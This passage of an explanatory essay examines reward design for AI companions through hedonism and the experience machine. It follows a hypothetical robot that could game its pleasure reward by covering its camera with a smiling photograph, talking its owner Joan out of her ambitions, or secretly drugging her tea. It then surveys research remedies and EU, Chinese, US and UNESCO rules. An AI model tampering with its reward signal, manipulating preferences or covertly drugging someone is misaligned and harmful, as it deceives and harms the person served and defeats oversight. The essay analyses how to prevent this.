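A better objection is the freebie problem (Weijers and Nicholls, 2018, *Freebie Problem*). No sensible person is completely certain that hedonism is true. If the two lives are equally pleasant, choosing the real one loses no pleasure, so even someone 99 per cent sure of hedonism should choose it in case reality matters. That choice is therefore weak evidence of how much anyone values reality. Kagan's businessman example has the same weakness, and the philosophers Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer add that people may prefer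 the real life for moral reasons, because it does some good in the world.

As guidance for designing a reward, however, the freebie is a strong point. A designer who is 99 per cent sure of hedonism should also want the agent to prefer the real life when the pleasure is equal. An agent rewarded only for pleasure would have no such preference and would bring about whichever was easier. Convincing Joan that her daughter has telephoned may well be easier than getting her daughter to telephone.

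Uncertainty about hedonism gives much less guidance when choosing the real life means giving up pleasure. Suppose a designer is 70 per cent confident in hedonism and must choose between a real life with pleasure worth 0.70 and a machine life with pleasure worth 0.95. If the real life has additional value v when hedonism is false, its expected value is 0.70 + 0.3 × v, which exceeds 0.95 only if v is more than about 0.83. Reality would have to be worth nearly as much as a lifetime of intense pleasure. Some people believe this, but the surveys don't show that most do.

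### When somebody else does the plugging in

In a 2012 paper on machine ethics, the AI researchers Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm considered what might happen if people gave a hugely powerful machine a simple moral rule such as maximising pleasure. They used thought experiments from moral philosophy, including Nozick's experience machine, to argue that human values are too complicated to specify so easily.

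Nozick's reader can refuse the machine, but Joan couldn't refuse the drug, because the companion would put it in her tea without telling her. Her case is closer to the philosopher Kieran Setiya's version, in which the victim doesn't know they have been plugged in. Setiya appeals to what we would want for someone we love, and we wouldn't want this for them.

One hedonist reply fails if the person is plugged in without consenting. Some philosophers suggest that plugging in might amount to dying, because the machine has to erase the memory of having chosen it and might break the continuity of the person's mind. A hedonist could then refuse to plug in for the sake of the pleasures that death would prevent. Bramble answers that if someone plugs you in while you sleep, there is no choice to erase, and being plugged in still doesn't seem best for you.

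The surveys don't support the companion here, even though people were more willing to put a stranger in the machine than themselves. Weijers asked what would be the best choice for Boris to make, not whether somebody else could make it for him secretly. A person could consistently think that the machine is the best choice for Boris and that nobody else should secretly make that choice for him.

Asking Joan afterwards wouldn't settle the matter either. In Weijers's study, 16 per cent of students would have entered Nozick's machine, while in De Brigard's, 46 per cent would have stayed in one when they knew nothing about their life outside. The comparison is rough because the stories and the students differed, but a companion that plugged people in first and asked permission later might get nearly three times as many agreements. Hedonists introduced status quo bias as a reason to discount people's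 refusals to enter, but it is an equally good reason to discount their agreement to stay. An agent, unlike a philosopher, can also choose whether people are already in the machine when it asks them.

### Pleasure without the novel

The drug in Joan's tea also differs from Nozick's machine because it would give her a feeling rather than a rich, false world.

How many people choose pleasure in surveys depends on what else they would keep. When Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with a pill in a 2018 study, the share who chose pleasure rose from 29 to 53 per cent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes part of the change to the more familiar method and part to the pill altering a person's mood without altering how they perceive the world. In 2021, by contrast, Kelly Inglis asked participants at a Chinese university about a future in which a machine gives every sentient being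 a constant, heroin-like high with no virtual world. Only 5.3 per cent said it was a good future that we should try to achieve. Because she asked about everybody's future rather than one person's welfare, moral views may have affected the answers. Some participants may also have imagined boredom, although the story ruled it out.

A mild dose in the tea resembles the pill. Joan would still see her daughter and play the piano badly, but she would enjoy it all more than it warranted. Most of Nozick's complaints don't apply, because she is still doing things in the real world, and he accepts that even the full machine could give acceptable pleasures in limited doses. Apart from the secrecy, the problem with the tea is that her feelings no longer fit her life. Nozick wanted a life to which happiness is a fitting response, and the drug makes her happy whatever her life is like.

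A constant, overwhelming dose resembles Inglis's machine. Joan wouldn't even seem to herself to be playing the piano. A mental-state theorist who thinks a good life consists in believing that one's desires are satisfied could approve of Nozick's tank but not of such a dose. Feldman's adjustment may do less to rule it out, because if Joan takes pleasure only in how she feels, she is enjoying something true.

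### What a hedonist can say against the tea

Hedonists' best objection to drugging Joan is that the drug may not work as promised. Tolerance may reduce the pleasure, as it did for many patients and drug users, and the companion may have misjudged the dose. But the risk has to be large to outweigh the gain. If the drug gives 0.95 when it works and leaves her at 0 when it fails, it beats a better life at 0.70 unless the chance of failure is above about 26 per cent. A capable agent could probably reduce the risk below that.

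Suppose Joan stops telephoning her daughter and two friends, and each of them loses 0.1. Together they lose 0.3, more than the 0.25 that Joan gains over the better life. But the companion could drug them too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a hedonistic utilitarian, who wants the greatest total happiness, should normally refuse to plug in and stay outside to persuade others to do it. Joan's companion feels nothing that we know of and would give up no pleasure by staying outside, so by the same reasoning it should drug everyone in turn.

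People would also stop cooperating if they learned that companions drug their owners. They would no longer let companions make their drinks, and they would lose the repaired hearing aids as well as the drugs. This is a good reason for a hedonist to oppose secret drugging as a general practice, but it depends on people finding out and minding.

Each of these objections would disappear if the drug were safe, permanent and available to everybody.

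### What only other theories can say

According to Silverstein, philosophers usually sort theories of well-being into three families: mental-state theories (including hedonism), desire theories and objective-list theories. On desire theories, a life goes well to the extent that the person actually gets what they want. On objective-list theories, things such as knowledge, friendship and achievement are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. A defence of autonomy is a different kind of view, because it concerns people's right to run their own lives, even when someone else could run them better.

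The table assumes a perfect drug that never weakens, harms nobody else and stays secret.

| View | Objection to drugging Joan | When the objection lapses |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | None | |
| Desire theory | She wants to play the piano well and to know what she is drinking | She comes to want the drug more |
| Objective-list theory | She loses achievement, knowledge or friendship | She keeps them, or the added pleasure outweighs them |
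| Defence of autonomy | Nobody asked her | She agrees freely and knows the facts |

Desire theory explains the refusals most naturally, since most people want to live in the real world. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the theory also implies that the machine is good for the minority who want it. An agent creates a worse problem, because the companion can change what Joan wants, much as Bob's recommender system did, and then satisfy the new desire. A desire theorist would have to say that desires produced this way don't count, and explain why others do.

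On objective-list theories, what is good for Joan doesn't depend on what she wants, so the companion gains nothing by persuading her. But objective-list theorists may have little objection to a mild dose, because most of their lists include pleasure and she would keep her friends and her piano.

The objection from autonomy applies to both the mild dose and the strong one, and hedonists can accept it. Hedonism concerns only Joan's welfare, so a hedonist can believe that the drug would be good for her and that the companion would still wrong her by giving it secretly. But a hedonist who believes this concedes that felt pleasure isn't enough to guide an agent's behaviour, even if Joan's welfare consists only of felt pleasure.

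Better sensors can stop a companion from faking Joan's pleasure, but not from inducing it. *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being* (2016) defines hedonism as the view that any two beings who felt the same pleasures and pains must have been equally well off over their lives. An ideal hedonimeter would measure only the feelings that count under this definition. If Joan's real life and a perfect imitation of it produced the same reading at every moment, they would earn the companion the same return, whatever the discount factor. To prefer the real one, the companion would need information beyond her feelings, such as whether her daughter really telephoned or whether Joan agreed to what was in the cup.

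## Can the incentive be removed by design or by law?

Design can remove much of the incentive to fake a person's happiness and some of the incentive to change what they want. It does less to stop an agent inducing pleasure directly, and current law hardly regulates rewards. Joan's companion robot could tape a photograph over the lens, talk her out of the piano or drug her tea. The table shows how far each remedy would prevent these acts.

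| Remedy | Faking the signal | Inducing the feeling | Changing the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow only a few harmless actions | Prevents it | Prevents it | Prevents it, if the robot can't talk freely |
| Reward only the next step | Prevents slow schemes | Fails if the drug acts fast | Prevents slow persuasion |
| Treat the smile as evidence | Works if the robot knows what causes smiles | Works if Joan may want more than pleasure | Fails |
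| Judge by the values she held before | Works if the judge sees the trick | Works if she would have objected | Removes the gain |
| Cut the path through the person | Works for sensors on the designer's list | Works only with a hard distinction | Removes the motive, not the side effects |
| Ask for consent | Little effect | Prevents secret doses | The robot can manufacture it |
| Combine several measures | Makes it harder | Needs a measure other than feeling | Helps a little |

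### Fewer actions or a shorter horizon

The joke teller was safe because its few actions could do no harm. Limiting Joan's companion in the same way would protect her, but it would remove most of what makes the companion useful. Even conversation would have to go, because it is enough by itself to flatter her or talk her out of an ambition.

Rewarding the robot only for the next step doesn't reduce its abilities, but it removes the reason to pursue a slow scheme like the ten-day takeover of the decoder. The robot still has reason to flatter Joan or give her a fast-acting drug.

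Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated how recommenders with long and short horizons change users' tastes. A recommender trained to maximise long-run engagement drove simulated users' tastes towards a single point, and a short-sighted one did the same to a lesser degree. On the researchers' measure of unwanted change, the long-run system did 35 per cent worse than the short-sighted one, which did 40 per cent worse than a system penalised for changing users.

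Carroll and colleagues noted in their later paper about Bob that it can also be hard to tell whether a system is short-sighted. A company might train ten versions of a companion to optimize only for the next reply, then keep the version with the best monthly figures. That choice brings back a monthly horizon, whatever discount factor the company used in training.

### The smile as evidence

Another approach is for the robot to treat smiles as evidence of what Joan wants instead of as its reward. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) sets this up as a two-player game, now called an assistance game. Both players receive the human's actual reward, but only the human knows the reward function. The robot starts with a range of guesses about what the human wants and revises them as it watches. If it sees that someone wants coffee in the morning,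 it learns to make coffee for them, without coming to want coffee itself.

Because both players gain when the robot understands what the human wants, the human has a reason to teach it. In one of the paper's examples, a person can make two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot can make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. Working alone, they would make two staples, worth 1.02. But a robot that sees two staples will probably conclude that the person strongly prefers staples and make 90, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, they lose 0.02, but the robot can infer that they have no strong preference and make 50 of each, worth 50.

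Now suppose Joan's companion robot assigns equal probability to her wanting a choir or a piano teacher. It mentions the choir and watches her face. If she wants the choir, she smiles 80 per cent of the time, and if she doesn't, 20 per cent. A smile raises the probability that she wants the choir from 0.5 to 0.8. If the robot picks the choir when she smiles and the piano teacher when she doesn't, it is right 80 per cent of the time. If it covers the lens with a photograph of her smiling, the camera shows a smile whatever she wants. The robot then learns nothing and is right only half the time, so covering the lens makes it worse at its job.

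This removes the motive for faking only if the robot knows why Joan smiles. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that what a robot should conclude from a person's action depends on the person's whole strategy, not just on the action. If the robot doesn't know that Joan smiles at compliments out of politeness, it will conclude that she wants more of them.

Uncertainty about what Joan wants also discourages drugging her. Suppose the drug is worth 0.95 if she cares only about pleasure and 0 if she also cares what is in her tea, while a better life is worth 0.70 in both cases. A robot that is 80 per cent sure she cares only about pleasure values the secret drug at 0.76, slightly more than the better life. Asking her first is worth 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90, because the robot can still choose the better life if she says no. But if the designer made the robot certain that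 Joan cares only about pleasure, it would have no reason to ask.

The game does not prevent the robot from changing Joan's tastes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the human's reward as fixed, so a robot built on their model can't represent such a change. If it talked her out of the piano, it would make the same mistake as the AI in the heroin example and take her later contentment as evidence that she had never much wanted to play.

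### The written reward as evidence

In *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), the robot also treats the reward function its designer wrote as evidence of what they meant, interpreting it in light of the situations they had in mind. If two reward functions would have produced the same behaviour in those situations, the robot considers them equally likely, even though the designer wrote only one.

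The researchers tested this on a grid called Lavaland. The training maps contained dirt, grass and a target, and the designer had not considered lava. In one version, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training. On the test maps, lava gave the same reading as the target on one sensor and the same reading as grass on the other. A robot that took its reward literally could head for the lava. The robot that reasoned about the designer's intentions went to a target that registered as one on both sensors.

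Joan's smile and her happiness are like the two sensors, because they rose and fell together while the designer was testing the companion. The designer could have meant either. With the invented scores from before, the options look like this:

| Option | If the designer meant smiles | If the designer meant felt pleasure | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph over the lens | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.675 | 0.40 |
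| Better life | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Drug in the tea | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.925 | 0.90 |

A robot that maximises the average over the two readings of the reward still picks the photograph over the better life. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had their robot plan for the worst case, which leads it to pick the better life. The drug beats both options under either rule, because both readings favour it. To block the drug, the designer would have to include a third reading, such as that Joan's life should go the way she wants. The researchers don't expect the method to work unless the robot's list of possible rewards contains something close to the true one.

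Planning for the worst case also makes the robot overcautious. It avoids lava, but it would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. Similarly, Joan's companion might never suggest a choir because nobody had tested one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think the robot should ask the designer when it is unsure.

They also found that the robot did worse when it saw the terrain only through a classifier trained on dirt, grass and targets, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target before the robot could reason about it. A smile decoder that reduces a photograph to "smile, 0.95" hides the evidence in the same way.

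### Judging the future by present values

Hibbard had admitted an error in his design for a machine rewarded for human happiness, which was that it would make people easier to satisfy. To address this error, he proposed a replacement in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012) that splits the work between two agents.

The first agent watches and learns but doesn't act. Many separate AI systems of roughly human ability talk with people, and the first agent uses the record of these conversations to build a model of the world that includes each person's values. Hibbard proves that it has no reason to do anything except report an accurate model, because its score depends only on how well the model fits an existing record, which it can't change.

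The second agent acts. It evaluates a possible future by having the model of each person rate that future between 0 and 1. In Hibbard's first version, the people living in that future did the rating, which would have brought back the old error. He therefore switched to the model of each person as they are now. The Joan who wants to play the piano rates the future in which she has given up, so the agent gains nothing by persuading her to give up. Hibbard also fixed the list of people at the start, because otherwise the agent could create new people who were easy to please.

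To favour those who are worst off, he passes each rating through a function that rises more and more slowly. One function with this property is

f(x) = x / (1 + x)

Raising an unhappy person's rating from 0.1 to 0.2 adds about 0.076 to the agent's reward, while raising a contented person's from 0.8 to 0.9 adds about 0.029. The agent therefore gains more than twice as much by helping the unhappy person.

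The design also discourages faking, because the agent evaluates a modelled world rather than a camera feed, and the model should include the tape on the lens. It guards against the drug only if the present Joan notices it. Hibbard lets each modelled person explore a future through an interactive display covering a short period. If the companion started drugging the tea months before that period, Joan might see a cheerful woman at breakfast and rate the scene highly. Hibbard concedes that his model people visualise a future rather than live it.

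People's present values can also be the wrong ones to serve. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns what a patient, Charlie, likes and then maximises it. If Charlie starts out approving of unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot keeps encouraging them, even if he would have come to question them without the chatbot. Hibbard wanted the second agent to relearn people's values periodically, perhaps at every step, and admitted that this carries risks. As with his 2004 plan, anyone the system had already changed would endorse the change.

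Hibbard offers no proof that the second agent avoids all unintended behaviour, and he knew of no practical way to compute its choices. He calls the design "intrusive and manipulative", though he thinks any superhuman AI probably would be. *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"* (Hibbard, 2019) compares the design with the computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal for machines that are uncertain about human preferences. Hibbard leaves open how people today would value futures in which their values had changed. Joan, for example, would probably hate to be talked out of the piano but might welcome becoming more patient.

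### Cutting the path through the person

A designer can calculate the reward as if the robot had no influence on some part of Joan, instead of choosing which Joan should judge. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls the protected part "delicate", meaning that it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, like somebody's political beliefs.

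In their example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and earns 10. Under the path-specific rule, the training program scores each action as if the person were still on the path, so the short way earns nothing and the agent goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short way, because it can still respond to where the person is but can't gain by moving them.

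*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) explains the underlying idea by asking whether an agent's choice would matter to its reward if it could set one thing directly, without affecting anything else. The person's position matters to the ordinary ice-cream agent's reward but not to the path-specific agent's.

Suppose the companion's designer marks Joan's tastes as delicate. When the companion talks her out of the piano, her smile score rises to 0.80, but the program estimates how much she would have smiled that day with her old tastes, perhaps 0.40, and uses that as the reward. The choir still brings a reward of 0.60, because she enjoys it with the tastes she already has, so the companion looks for a choir.

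The designer can add the camera and the decoder to the delicate list. The companion then receives the reward it would have received with the lens uncovered and the decoder unaltered, so it gains nothing by tampering with either.

The drug is harder to handle because it acts on Joan's feelings. The hearing aid and the choir also raise her score by making her feel better, so if the designer marked her feelings as delicate, every option would earn 0.40 and the companion would have no reason to do anything for her. The designer has to separate feelings caused by events in Joan's life from feelings caused by chemicals in her brain, and then decide what to do about coffee, wine with friends and her prescribed antidepressant. A hedonist has no reason to draw that line except as a precaution.

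The method also requires the designer to know what would have happened otherwise. Farquhar and colleagues show that, beyond a single step, experiments can't reveal these effects without further assumptions, so the designer needs a good simulation. For Joan, the simulation would have to predict how much she would smile with tastes she no longer has.

An agent with no incentive to change people can still change them. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on simulated recommenders whose users become more interested in whatever they see. It slowed but didn't stop the drift in users' tastes, without much loss of accuracy, and tastes drifted somewhat even with random recommendations. The method makes an agent safe only if the delicate part is also stable, meaning that actions taken for other reasons rarely damage it. A companion that takes Joan to choir practice three times a week may end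 her interest in the piano without having any incentive to.

The penalty in Carroll and colleagues' 2022 simulation counts side effects as well. The system first learns from past data how users' tastes respond to recommendations. It then estimates how they would have developed under random recommendations, which the researchers treat as a rough stand-in for having no recommender. The penalty depends on how much better the chosen items score under the new tastes than under the undisturbed ones. If Joan scores 0.80 with her new tastes and would have scored 0.40 with her old ones, the gap is 0.40:

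penalised reward = 0.80 − w × 0.40

Here w is the weight of the penalty. Persuasion beats the choir's 0.60 unless w is above 0.5, so a weak penalty reduces the reward for manipulation but doesn't remove the incentive. A strong one also penalises good changes, as when Joan comes to love a kind of music she had never heard. The researchers accept that their method will penalise some harmless systems, and they tested it only on simulated users.

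### Asking for permission

Asking Joan before acting would rule out the secret drug, and asking afterwards would let her object to anything she regretted. But an agent that gains when she says yes has a reason to steer her toward that answer.

Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing people's worries about their health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly, feeling no guilt and sincerely approving of what the assistant did, though she would have been horrified by this when she made the request. Carroll and colleagues note that the usual way of training chatbots on people's ratings resembles rewarding the assistant for Alice's later satisfaction, and can lead a model to win approval by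 flattering people, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

Consent beforehand is safer, but the agent still chooses when and how to ask. Suppose Joan would agree to the drug on one evening in five, when she is tired or lonely. A companion that asks every evening has an 89 per cent chance of getting a yes within ten days (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A designer could make a refusal final, or have her daughter or her doctor ask instead, since neither would gain a higher smile score from her answer.

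A consent requirement also has to specify which actions it covers. Few people would want a robot that asks permission before each kind remark, but many such remarks together can change what someone wants. Carroll and colleagues' mathematical model can't directly represent a person's wish not to be influenced in a certain way, and they suggest that adding such wishes would capture autonomy better.

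### Several measures, including slow ones

A trick that raises one measure may not raise another. Wang and colleagues used this idea in PERM, which has a harmonic mean of three scores and a simulated bystander. Joan's designer could combine Joan's smile score with her own weekly rating of how she feels. The photograph would raise the smile score but not the rating.

The drug would raise both. To catch it, the designer needs a measure of something other than feeling, such as how much time Joan spends with friends. Suppose the drugged Joan scores 0.90 for smiles, 0.95 for her own rating and 0.30 for time with friends, while the better life scores 0.60, 0.70 and 0.70:

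drug: 3 / (1/0.90 + 1/0.95 + 1/0.30) ≈ 0.55

better life: 3 / (1/0.60 + 1/0.70 + 1/0.70) ≈ 0.66

Adding friendship to the reward makes the better life score higher. But a hedonist can justify adding it only as a predictor of pleasure, and with a perfect drug friendship would no longer predict pleasure.

A slower measure, such as a conversation with a nurse every three months, could reveal tolerance, dependence or regret that a daily score misses. Four conversations a year are too few to train on, so they work better as a check that can stop the companion than as part of its reward. But if the company keeps discarding versions that fail the check, it gradually selects for companions whose users seem well to nurses.

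Using several measures protects Joan only if they fail independently. If each of three checks fails to catch a trick 20 per cent of the time and their errors are unrelated, all three miss it 0.8 per cent of the time. If one language model does all the checking, as in PERM, they could all miss it close to 20 per cent of the time. The filters that Williams and colleagues added to their simulated therapist had a related weakness, because the chatbot learned from the harmful replies that got through.

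### What the law covers

Carroll and colleagues add that companies build real systems under economic pressures that often conflict with users' well-being. A company that profits from faked or induced smiles has little reason to adopt any of these designs unless someone requires it to.

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Another clause bans exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation in a harmful way. The Act covers techniques that distort behaviour even if that is not their objective, and the European Commission's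 guidelines recognise that a system can pick up manipulative techniques in training, including training on human feedback. The harm condition leaves a gap that a hedonist might welcome but Nozick would not, because deceiving people into lasting contentment might not count as harm under the Act.

Article 5 also bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. A commercial version of Tega, the robot that read preschool children's faces, would probably be illegal in an EU classroom. The ban covers emotions inferred from biometric data such as faces, voices and heartbeats. Under the Commission's guidelines, it doesn't cover judging mood from written text. The Act's preamble also excludes detecting an obvious expression such as a smile, unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. The ban doesn't apply to Joan's companion because it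 works in her home, but the Act requires whoever deploys an emotion recognition system to tell the people exposed to it. Most research and development before a product reaches the market is exempt. The Act doesn't prohibit using measured feeling as a training reward.

China's 2026 rules on human-like interaction services deal with companion chatbots directly. The Cyberspace Administration of China's December 2025 draft came closer than the EU's Act to naming the incentive. It barred providers from designing services with the goal of making users dependent, controlling their psychology or replacing their social lives. It also required providers to let users leave easily and to remind them to take a break after two hours of continuous use. Providers would need a user's separate consent to train models on their conversations, unless other laws allowed it. This would restrict training on real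 customers' moods but not training on simulated users, because that doesn't require anyone's consent.

New York and California were among the first US states to regulate companion chatbots, but neither state's law regulates what chatbots are rewarded for in training. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to disclose in certain circumstances that the user is talking to a machine. California adds protections for children, including a reminder to take a break at least every three hours. An early version of its bill would also have required operators to take reasonable steps to keep chatbots from encouraging people to use them more, but legislators removed that provision before the bill passed.

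UNESCO adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It asks governments to protect mental privacy and freedom of thought, calls for explicit consent, and advises against using neurotechnology on healthy children or to monitor workers' productivity. It also covers data from other sensors that can reveal a person's mental state, so it could apply to a pulse sensor as well as an EEG cap. The recommendation isn't binding, and its consent rules mostly concern access to the data, so someone who agrees to share a brain signal hasn't necessarily agreed to let a machine try to raise it.
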